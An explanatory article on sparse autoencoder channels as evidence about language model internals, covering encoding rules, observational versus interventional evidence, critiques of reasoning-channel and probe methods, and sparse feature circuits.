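# Sparse autoencoder channel activations as evidence about how language models work

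## What a sparse autoencoder channel is and what kind of evidence it gives

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each activation using a handful of active channels out of many thousands. Many papers call these channels "features" or "latents". Researchers record which channels are active while the model processes a text and treat this record as evidence about how the model arrives at its output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes as an attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks.

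Different prompts would have produced a different record of activations, and the record contains no evidence of any computation that the prompts didn't trigger.

### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear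 projection and adds its output back, so layers communicate only through the stream. The model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

The coordinates of the residual stream vector have no special status, so there is little reason to expect that they can be interpreted one at a time. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

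Neurons inside an MLP layer look more promising because each applies its own nonlinear step, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns little from knowing that it fired.

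The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, but this is tolerable if only a few concepts are present at a time. A neuron's axis then overlaps with several meaningful directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a flat projection, which mixes the variables of a higher-dimensional object. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that some neurons still respond to a single concept, often in the same layer as polysemantic ones.

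Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several different inputs. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for both, even though the example involves no superposition. A and B do not have separate directions that overlap, because the neuron responds to both in the same way.

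### How an SAE encodes and decodes an activation

An SAE gives up on the neurons' axes and learns directions of its own. In the form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use, an SAE with M channels, trained on activations of n numbers (M being much larger than n), computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x = W_dec z + b_dec + error

Here x is the model's activation at one token. Each row of W_enc is one channel's encoder direction. The SAE takes the dot product of that row with x and adds a bias, which gives the channel's pre-activation. The rule σ then decides which pre-activations survive. The numbers in z are the channel activations, and nearly all of them are zero. Each column of W_dec is a channel's decoder direction, and the decoder adds up these columns, weighted by z, to rebuild x. The full set of channels is the SAE's dictionary. (Some versions subtract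 a bias from x before encoding, but since the encoder is linear up to σ, this only changes b_enc.)

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error while keeping z sparse, in most designs by adding a penalty on how many channels are active or how large their activations are. Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 channels on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million channels on GPT-4.

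The standard loss contains no term for what the model does next, so training can keep a channel that helps rebuild x even if no later layer uses its direction. This is a limitation, but Bricken and colleagues note that because training ignores a channel's downstream effects, researchers can use those effects as a separate check. Training also does not single out one correct dictionary. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), an SAE supplies a sparse basis that fits its training data, but this does not show that the basis corresponds to a unique set of concepts.

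The error term belongs in the equation because it contains some of what the model uses, and no channel represents that part. In the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues trained on the small model Pythia-70M for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with their SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation. The SAE scored 98.2% against a baseline in which they set the activation to zero, but the resulting prediction loss was what one would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The compute comparison seems the fairer measure, because setting the activation to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well against it.

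### A small example, and three selection rules

Take an activation of two numbers and a dictionary of three channels. Let each channel's encoder and decoder directions be the same, and set all biases to zero. Channel A has direction (0.6, 0.8), channel B has (0.8, −0.6) and channel C has (−1, 0). The activation is x = (1.6, 1.3). The pre-activations are

A: 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 2.0

B: 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.5

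C: −1 × 1.6 + 0 × 1.3 = −1.6

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, so z = (2.0, 0.5, 0). Decoding gives 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.6, 1.3), which is exactly x. The first coordinate of x, 1.6, is the sum of 1.2 from channel A and 0.4 from channel B, but nobody could work out those two contributions from that coordinate alone.

The TopK rule keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, only A stays nonzero, so the reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6), and (0.4, −0.3) goes into the error. The JumpReLU rule gives each channel a threshold θ, leaves pre-activations above θ unchanged, and sets those below it to zero. With θ = 1 for every channel, the result for this activation is the same as under TopK with k = 1.

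A second activation, (2.4, 0.7), separates the two rules. A's pre-activation is still 2.0, but B's has risen to 1.5.

| Activation | Pre-activations of A, B, C | ReLU | TopK with k = 1 | JumpReLU with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.3) | 2.0, 0.5, −1.6 | A and B active, no error | A active, error (0.4, −0.3) | A active, error (0.4, −0.3) |
| (2.4, 0.7) | 2.0, 1.5, −2.4 | A and B active, no error | A active, error (1.2, −0.9) | A and B active, no error |

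Under TopK, channel B is zero for the second activation only because A was larger. If A had been weak, B would have fired at the same strength of 1.5. So whether a channel is active can depend on how strongly other channels respond, as well as on how strongly x points in its direction.

ReLU does best on both rows of this example, but the other rules can help with real pre-activations, which are messier. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a common case in which a channel's pre-activation is high when its concept is present, and low but still slightly positive when it is absent. ReLU lets all the slightly positive values through. Lowering the encoder bias would remove them, but it would also shrink the activation when the concept is present. A threshold removes the weak values, including any that do reflect the concept, and leaves the strong ones at full size.

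TopK also fixes the number of active channels in advance, while under JumpReLU the number can vary. For example, experiments in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the pre-activations of SAEs with a target of 256 active channels, and the number fell to 122 and 203 at the two noisiest settings.

### Prompts, interventions and weights

A mechanism is the computation inside the model that produces a behaviour, whether or not a given prompt triggers it. A circuit is a researcher's claim that a small set of model parts and the connections between them carry out a mechanism. The parts can be SAE channels, as in the circuits of Marks and colleagues.

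The prompt set is the inputs on which a researcher records activations or runs interventions. Some prompt sets consist of contrast pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical prompts that call for different answers. For example, Marks and colleagues use "The teacher" and "The teachers". The model should assign a higher probability to "is" after the first and to "are" after the second. Because the prompts differ in little besides grammatical number, a channel whose activation differs between them probably has something to do with number.

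Ablation means setting a channel's activation to zero, or to a reference value such as its average over the prompt set, and then continuing the model's computation. Steering means adding a multiple of the channel's decoder direction to the model's activation. Steering works even at a token where the channel's activation was zero, so it can push the model into states that the prompt would never have produced.

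All of these yield activation-space evidence, which comes from the values inside the model while it processes particular prompts. Weight-space evidence comes from the parameters of the model and the SAE, and needs no prompt. Suppose that a channel in a later layer has encoder direction (1, 0). Its dot product with channel A's decoder direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 0.6. If we ignore the rescaling that most models apply between layers, each unit of A's activation therefore adds 0.6 to the later channel's pre-activation along the direct path through the residual stream. This applies to every text, which is an advantage, but the dot product would be 0.6 even if no text ever activated both channels. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* warns that large weights of this sort can connect components that never interact on real data.

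### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a researcher is studying why a model refuses harmful requests and has found a channel that seems to be involved. The researcher might make at least four claims about it.

1. The channel fires on these prompts.
2. Its firing goes with a behaviour: it tends to be active when the model refuses and silent when the model complies.
3. Changing it changes the behaviour: when the researcher ablates the channel, the model refuses less often.
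4. It belongs to the mechanism on all relevant inputs, including requests in other languages and jailbreaks (prompts that people design to get around refusals) that nobody has tried.

A channel's activation is a measurement. Given the SAE and the prompts, there can be little dispute about whether the channel fires, but this doesn't establish what the channel represents.

To show that the channel's firing correlates with refusal, the researcher needs both prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it doesn't. Even if the correlation is perfect, the channel might be responding to violent vocabulary, which is common in the requests that the model refuses, while something else causes the refusal. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as a worked example, and they say that observation supports only the conclusion that refusal is decodable from the layer, not that the layer computes it.

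Ablation partly addresses the violent-vocabulary problem. If refusals drop when the researcher turns off only that channel, then the channel's value affects refusal. Joshi and colleagues accept this only under the conditions tested, because the experiment does not show that the channel is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect would carry over to new jailbreaks. Steering effects are even weaker evidence in one respect, because the channel may have been inactive on those prompts until the experimenter increased its activation. In that case, the experiment shows that the direction can cause refusal even though the model was not using it on those prompts.

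The claim about all relevant inputs differs in kind because it covers prompts outside the prompt set. It is not a counterfactual claim, though the two are easy to confuse. Counterfactuals are the top rung of the "causal ladder" that Joshi and colleagues borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, above association and intervention. A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as what change to the activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which the jailbreak worked. A correct answer would not show what happens on any other prompt. Extending a result from the tested prompts to all relevant ones requires either much better coverage or an argument for why the model should behave the same way on the untested prompts.

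Bricken and colleagues consider a dictionary useful for interpretation if it meets three conditions. First, people must be able to describe when each channel is active, on diverse data that includes inputs made up to test the description. Second, the channel's downstream effects must fit that description. Third, the channels together must explain a significant part of what the layer does. Researchers often look first at a list of the texts on which a channel fires most strongly, but such a list meets only part of the first condition.

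### What a zero can mean

A channel's activation is zero most of the time, and researchers would like to draw conclusions from these zeros as well as from its nonzero activations. For example, if a channel associated with deception stays at zero through a thousand conversations, they may be tempted to conclude that the model was not deceiving anyone.

The channel's inactivity has at least three explanations, all of which produce the same recorded number. The model may have no such mechanism. It may have one that none of the thousand conversations triggered. Or the mechanism may have run without the channel registering it, for instance because the pre-activation fell below a threshold, as channel B's did in the first row of the table.

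Using more prompts only partly helps. A more varied set makes researchers less likely to miss a dormant mechanism, but adding another thousand conversations much like the first thousand adds little. If the channel doesn't respond to the mechanism, it will read zero even on the right prompt, and the researcher will count that as more evidence that the mechanism is absent. Detecting this failure requires evidence of the mechanism that doesn't depend on the channel, such as the model's behaviour or a measurement on the full activation, including the reconstruction error.

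An analogy from Joshi and colleagues fits the dormant case well. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look, weigh and feel the same, and the difference shows only when someone brings a magnet near them. Similarly, if no prompt in a set activates the mechanism, a model that has it and a model that lacks it will give identical readings.

Some channels never fire, for reasons that may have little to do with the model's mechanisms. In the 16-million-channel SAE of Gao and colleagues, 7% of the channels were dead, meaning that they had not activated once in 10 million tokens. Without special precautions during training, up to 90% of the channels in their experiments were dead.

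## Evidence from watching which channels fire

A dictionary's channels come without labels, so researchers have to work out which few of the tens of thousands bear on the subject of their study, such as refusal or arithmetic. Most start by running the model on many texts, without changing anything inside it, and recording the activations. They then look for channels whose activity correlates with that subject. This takes little compute because one pass over the texts covers every channel, but it can turn up many false positives.

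### Labels from top-activating texts

To label a channel, researchers collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They usually check the resulting one-sentence explanation by testing how well it lets a language model predict the channel's activation in new contexts (Paulo and Belrose, 2026, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*).

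Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a typical test of channel descriptions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of each channel's top-activating passages and asked for a short description of the channel. They then assembled 100 test passages, 50 in which the channel fires at varying strengths and 50 random ones in which it doesn't. A second GPT-4o-mini instance classified the passages as firing or not firing from the description alone. The channel's score is the share of passages classified correctly, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

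Paulo and Belrose object that a score like this makes it hard to separate how interpretable the channel is from how good the explaining and guessing are. The score can also mislead because half of the test passages activate the channel, while very few passages of ordinary text do. Suppose a channel fires in 1% of ordinary passages and the guesser is right 90% of the time on both halves of the test set, for a score of 0.9. In 10,000 ordinary passages, the channel fires in 100. The guesser would correctly pick out 90 of those, but would also pick out 990 of the 9,900 passages in which the channel doesn't fire. Only one in twelve of the passages it picked would activate the channel.

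Random passages are easy to rule out. If a channel fires on the word "wait" in worked solutions to maths problems, the labels "mathematical reasoning" and "the word *wait* in a solution" might both score well, because random web text rarely contains either. The score is also weak evidence of sensitivity, which is how often the channel fires on texts that fit its label.

### Differences, correlations and probes

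A researcher who starts from a behaviour rather than from a channel can run two classes of prompt and rank every channel by how differently it fires on them. The simplest ranking uses the difference in mean activation. Dividing that by the spread of the activations gives a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (mean in class 1 − mean in class 2) / pooled standard deviation

A channel has an activation at every token, so the researcher first reduces its activations on each text to one number, such as their maximum or average. If these numbers average 3 for one class of texts and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, then Cohen's d is 1. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

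If the behaviour varies by degree, such as the log-probability the model gives the right answer, researchers can correlate it with the channel's activation. They can also train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts the behaviour from one or more channels. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these methods are closely related for a single channel. Rescaling the correlation gives the probe's coefficient, as does rescaling the difference in class means for a yes-or-no behaviour. Each measures how activation and behaviour vary together across the chosen prompts.

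Probes on channels are not the best way to simply detect a concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), by David Chanin, cites experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues in which plain logistic regression beat probes on SAE channels when data were scarce, when labels were noisy, and when the test data differed from the training data.

### Channels that seemed to represent reasoning

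Several groups have looked for reasoning channels by comparing activations on texts that work through a problem step by step with activations on texts that don't. A channel that fires more on the step-by-step texts may only be detecting words that are common in them, such as "wait", "but" and "let", just as an apparent refusal channel may only be detecting violent vocabulary.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how many candidates have this problem. They took 1,000 texts from each of two collections of worked reasoning, one on hard maths problems and one on general questions, and 1,000 from a large collection of web text, using chunks of 64 tokens. In each of 22 configurations (a model, a layer and a reasoning collection), they ranked the channels by Cohen's d and kept the top 100. For the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill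 models, which make up 14 of the configurations, the average d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they looked like reasoning channels by the usual standard of contrast.

Next, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They tried several methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them, or inserting them along with the words that usually precede them. Inserting a word like "wait" adds no reasoning to a web text, yet between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration, became significantly more active.

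That range includes effects as small as d = 0.2, and Ma and colleagues classified each channel by the strongest effect that any insertion method produced. Both choices raise the figure. Over the same 14 configurations, 74% of candidates showed at least a small effect, but only 44% showed a large one. A channel that tracked reasoning might still respond slightly to an inserted "therefore", so 44% seems the safer estimate of the share of candidates that are mainly word detectors.

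For the candidate channels that didn't react to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples. They gave it texts that activated a channel, and it proposed a pattern that the channel might detect. It then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the channel, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the argument but should not activate it. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation exceeded half the channel's maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if its activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

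The study examined 248 channels and classified none as a genuine reasoning channel. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", and others to formal openings such as "We are given".

Zero out of 248 is striking, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how often a well-understood channel survives the same ten rounds of directed search. Many channels that researchers accept would probably fail. The standard is also strict, because a single channel must follow reasoning through every change of wording. Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out channels that mix verbal cues with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that the model spreads over many channels.

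They also give a reason to expect sparse training to produce word detectors. Suppose the activation on a reasoning text is the sum of a cue that always points in the same direction and a part that varies with the argument and spreads over many directions. In their idealised SAE, which has exactly the right directions and a penalty of λ on the size of the activations, the best code shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. Suppose the cue has size 1 and the varying part also has size about 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, so each of its coordinates is typically about 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. About 95% of the varying part's coordinates become zero, and it keeps only around 1% of its squared size. This model leaves out how real SAEs learn their directions, and Ma and colleagues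 offer it as motivation for the tests rather than as proof.

Their last check was to steer Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with the three top candidates. The abstract reports "minimal changes", but steering with two of the three channels cut accuracy on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6% in one case and 20.2% in the other. This is weak evidence either way about reasoning, since a large enough push along any of many directions will disrupt a model.

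### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

If high scores showed that an SAE had found the model's own concepts, an SAE that couldn't learn properly should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues built three such SAEs. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and the second did the same with its encoder directions. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 channels.

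These baselines and fully trained SAEs get nearly the same headline scores. On the labelling test described above, the baselines score 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. On predicting a concept from the single best channel, the scores are 0.69 and 0.72. A third test checks whether researchers can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing other facts, by transplanting channel values from another city's name. The baselines score 0.73 on this test and the trained SAEs 0.72.

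These numbers somewhat overstate how well the random baselines perform. The soft-frozen SAE matches full training most consistently, but it isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to the starting one. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore turn every channel a long way towards a useful direction without breaking the constraint.

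The strictly frozen SAEs do worse than fully trained ones on most measures. With 160 active channels, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explains 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. On the editing test, the frozen versions of another design, BatchTopK, score about 0.6, while the trained version scores a little over 0.7. Only about 30% of the channels in the frozen-encoder SAE score above 0.7 on labelling.

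Probing is the exception. At 225 active channels, the SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.70, the same as the trained SAE, and the one with a frozen encoder scores 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of channels will line up with any given concept by chance. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The closest of 73,728 random directions in this space has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given direction, about four times the typical value. A researcher who searches a whole dictionary for the channel that best predicts a concept should therefore compare that channel with the best one from a random dictionary, rather than with random guessing.

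The labelling result also makes sense because an SAE with a soft-frozen decoder still has a free encoder, which determines when each channel fires. A good label describes only when the channel fires, so it can be accurate even if the channel's decoder direction is still largely random. The label therefore offers little guidance about the effects of steering with that channel.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 directions active on average, and trained SAEs with matching settings. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common directions. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered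 99.9% of them, so the task was possible in principle. Real activations aren't made up of independent parts like this, but the result suggests that a dictionary may have no channel for a rare concept even if it reconstructs the activations well overall.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) went further and randomised the language model itself. SAEs trained on these random transformers produced channels about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random transformer has learned nothing about language, so whatever its channels' labels describe must come from the text and the architecture. The later conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim to "many settings".

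The scores may also be flawed. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that two of its measures fail so many checks that nobody should use them to evaluate SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs.

### What the prompts leave undetermined

The checks so far concern what a channel detects. Guo, Li and Chen study its effects. They prove that a record of activations and outputs, made without changing anything, is in general not enough to determine what a change would do.

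Write H for the model's activation on a prompt and F(H) for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activation. For steering, the edit is the same on every prompt, while for ablation it depends on how active the channel was. The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of the activation changes. For small edits, the average effect is approximately

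α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

where E is the average over prompts. This is the attribution score of the intervention.

Now let V be the set of directions that one can build from differences between the activations on the prompts. If all the activations lie on a line, V is that line. Pick one prompt's activation, x₁, and any vector ζ at right angles to V, and define a second function

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

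On every prompt, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two functions give the same output. Every correlation, difference in means and probe coefficient is therefore the same for both. But the gradient of F_ζ has an extra term ζ, which shifts the attribution score by ūᵀζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū doesn't lie entirely within V, one can choose ζ to make the score any real number. This is Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues.

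A case with two coordinates shows the problem. Suppose that h₂ = 0 on every prompt, and that the recorded activations are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), with outputs 1, 2 and 4. The function F = h₁ fits the data perfectly, and so does F′ = h₁ + 5h₂. Consider a channel whose encoder and decoder directions are both (0.6, 0.8). With no bias, its activations are 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4, perfectly correlated with the output, so any observational method would rank it at the top. If a researcher steers along (0.6, 0.8), the output rises at a rate of

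0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 under F

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6 under F′

A probe fitted to the same data would predict a rate of 1/0.6, about 1.7, which is wrong in both cases. Replacing the 5 with −2 gives a third function that fits the data just as well, but with this function steering lowers the output. Only steering along (1, 0), the direction in which the prompts vary, has the same effect under all three functions.

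The proposition assumes that adding any linear term to a candidate for F gives another candidate. Someone with grounds for excluding F′, for example because they know that the later layers ignore h₂, could conclude more from the same record. Assuming that F is smooth doesn't help, because adding a linear term to a smooth function leaves it smooth. Adding a single prompt with h₂ = 1 would distinguish F from F′, and if the prompts varied in every direction, the proposition would no longer apply to any steering edit.

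Activations have thousands of coordinates, but n prompts can vary in at most n − 1 directions. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, more than 99.9% of the typical steering edit lay outside the directions that the prompts covered. The figure is this high partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts in a group.

### How far probes miss the effect of an intervention

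A researcher with access to a language model's weights knows the function it computes and can compute the gradient on each prompt with one backward pass, a technique known as attribution patching. Guo and colleagues use this to break down the gap between a probe's prediction and the attribution score. They give a small example of each of the three sources of error, and the last column of the table below adds the full effect of the edit.

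| Source of error | Activations on the prompts | Output | Edit | Probe | Gradient | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output curves between prompts | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The probe uses a coordinate that merely accompanies the one that matters | Two coordinates, always equal | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The edit is largest where the model is most sensitive | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

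The second row is probably the most familiar because it shows simple correlation without causation. In the third row, the probe happens to match the full effect exactly, while the gradient is off by a factor of two because it describes only small changes and an ablation may not be small.

Guo and colleagues measured how large the errors are in four real models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), with one public SAE for each. They used eleven tasks, including capital cities, occupations, antonyms and two-digit subtraction. They selected channels on 7,063 prompts and tested the predictions on another 1,755.

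For each task, they steered with the ten channels that had the largest probe coefficients. The coefficients overstated the measured effect by a factor of roughly 130 to 400, depending on the model, and the gradient came closer than the coefficients for all 380 pairs of channel and task. The gradient's success was almost guaranteed, because the steering steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. They ran a more informative test on a second group of channels, selected with a statistical importance test called FDFI. When they steered by as much as the channel's maximum activation, the gradient was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of pairs. At five times the maximum, that rose to 65–74%.

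Ablation is a better test because the experimenter can't choose a convenient step size. Guo and colleagues zeroed one channel at a time, at every token except the first, and checked whether each method had predicted the direction of the change in the answer's log-probability. Among cases where the log-probability changed, gradients predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% and probes in 17–35%.

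The probes' 17–35% is below the 50% that a coin toss would give, largely because they used only the activation at the last token. If a channel fires earlier in the prompt but is silent at the end, the probe predicts that ablating it will change nothing, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong. Probes that average over all the tokens mostly avoid this problem, but their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution score for 16–54% of channels, depending on the model and the type of average, and still tended to be several times too large.

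FDFI can rank a channel highly even when ablating it barely affects the output. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349, and FDFI selected 39 channels for this task. Ablating the channel it ranked first changed the activation a lot but raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the channel it ranked 23rd changed the activation a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so that channel had been lowering the probability of the answer. The gradient predicted both results fairly closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, under a rule that required selection by gradient to beat FDFI on the task, so it can't show how common the problem is.

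For that, they compared whole sets of up to ten channels on prompts that hadn't been used to select them. Sets chosen by attribution score had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. The advantage over FDFI was less certain. It appeared in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval that allows for variation between tasks includes zero. A good observational method may therefore choose channels nearly as well as attribution does, even if its scores don't predict what each channel will do. A channel with a large effect on the answer isn't necessarily the right one for a given concept, because it can change the answer for unrelated reasons.

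Gradients fill the gap that Proposition 1 describes, but only at the prompts where someone computes them. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the model's true function is h₁ when h₁ is below 10, and h₁ + 5(h₁ − 10)h₂ above that. At every prompt with h₂ = 0 and h₁ below 10, the gradient correctly gives a slope of 0.6 for steering along (0.6, 0.8). At a prompt with h₂ = 0 and h₁ = 11, the slope is 4.6.

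## Evidence from intervening on channels

Researchers can't determine what a channel does from its recorded activations alone, so they also change its activation and measure what happens to the output. The effect they measure is real, but it depends on the prompt, the replacement value, and whether other parts of the model can compensate for the change.

Much of this work builds on sparse feature circuits, a method that Marks and colleagues posted in 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025. The method searches all the channels in a model for the few hundred that matter most to one behaviour.

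### How to build a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues start by inserting SAEs into the running model. At each attention layer, each MLP layer and each point between layers in the residual stream, they replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. This sum equals x, so the output doesn't change. But the computation now runs through the channel activations, so a researcher can change one of them while leaving the rest alone. The error remains as a separate, uninterpretable node.

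The method also needs contrast pairs and a metric m that summarises the output in one number. Take "The teachers" as the clean prompt and "The teacher" as the corrupted one, and let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node with activation a is the change in m when the model processes the clean prompt but a takes its value from the corrupted one:

IE = m(clean, with a set to a_corrupted) − m(clean)

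Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every node. Gemma-2-2B, the larger of the two models in the study, has about 1.3 million SAE channels at each token, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect with attribution patching, the gradient method described earlier. For a contrast pair, it gives

score = (gradient of m with respect to a, at a_clean) × (a_corrupted − a_clean)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for every node at once. Suppose channel A responds to plural nouns. Its activation is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4. Its score is 0.4 × (0.5 − 3.0) = −1.0, so setting A to its value on the corrupted prompt should lower the model's preference for "are" by about 1.0.

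The gradient at 3.0 can give the wrong score if the effect levels off. Suppose instead that m rises by 0.8 per unit of A's activation up to 2.0 and is flat beyond that. The gradient at 3.0 and the score are then both zero, although moving A to 0.5 would lower m by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. Marks and colleagues use ten, which here would be 0.5, 0.75 and so on up to 2.75. Six of them lie below 2.0, so the average gradient is 0.48 and the score is 0.48 × (−2.5) = −1.2, which matches the actual change in m. In their models, attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but gave scores that were too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients in their experiments.

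They then average each node's score over all the pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. This step can drop a node that raises m on some pairs and lowers it on others, because its scores can cancel out. They also score connections by how much an earlier node affects m through one particular later node while the nodes between them keep their clean values.

### Testing the circuit

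If a circuit is right, it should be enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it should destroy the behaviour. For the first test, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit C to its average over the prompts and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the metric for the intact model and m(∅) is the metric with every node at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. For the second test, completeness, they ablate the circuit and compute the same ratio for what remains, which should be close to 0.

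Both tests used held-out sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, sometimes with a distracting noun between them, as in "The secretaries near the cars". About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B recovered most of the behaviour. Recovering half of it with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the behaviour.

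The comparison makes the channels look somewhat better than they are. Some of the nodes are reconstruction errors, each a whole vector rather than one number, and leaving out the residual-stream errors severely disrupts the model. The faithfulness test also excludes the first third of each circuit, because nodes in early layers respond to particular words and the held-out sentences use different words.

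Circuits small enough for a person to read recover much less of the model's behaviour. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues studied a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 in Gemma, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of the channels detect the subject's number and promote the matching verb form. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help to move information about the subject's number to the end of the clause. This account is plausible, and the circuits for sentences with a prepositional phrase share over 85% of the same channels, but about four-fifths of the behaviour depends on nodes outside the circuits.

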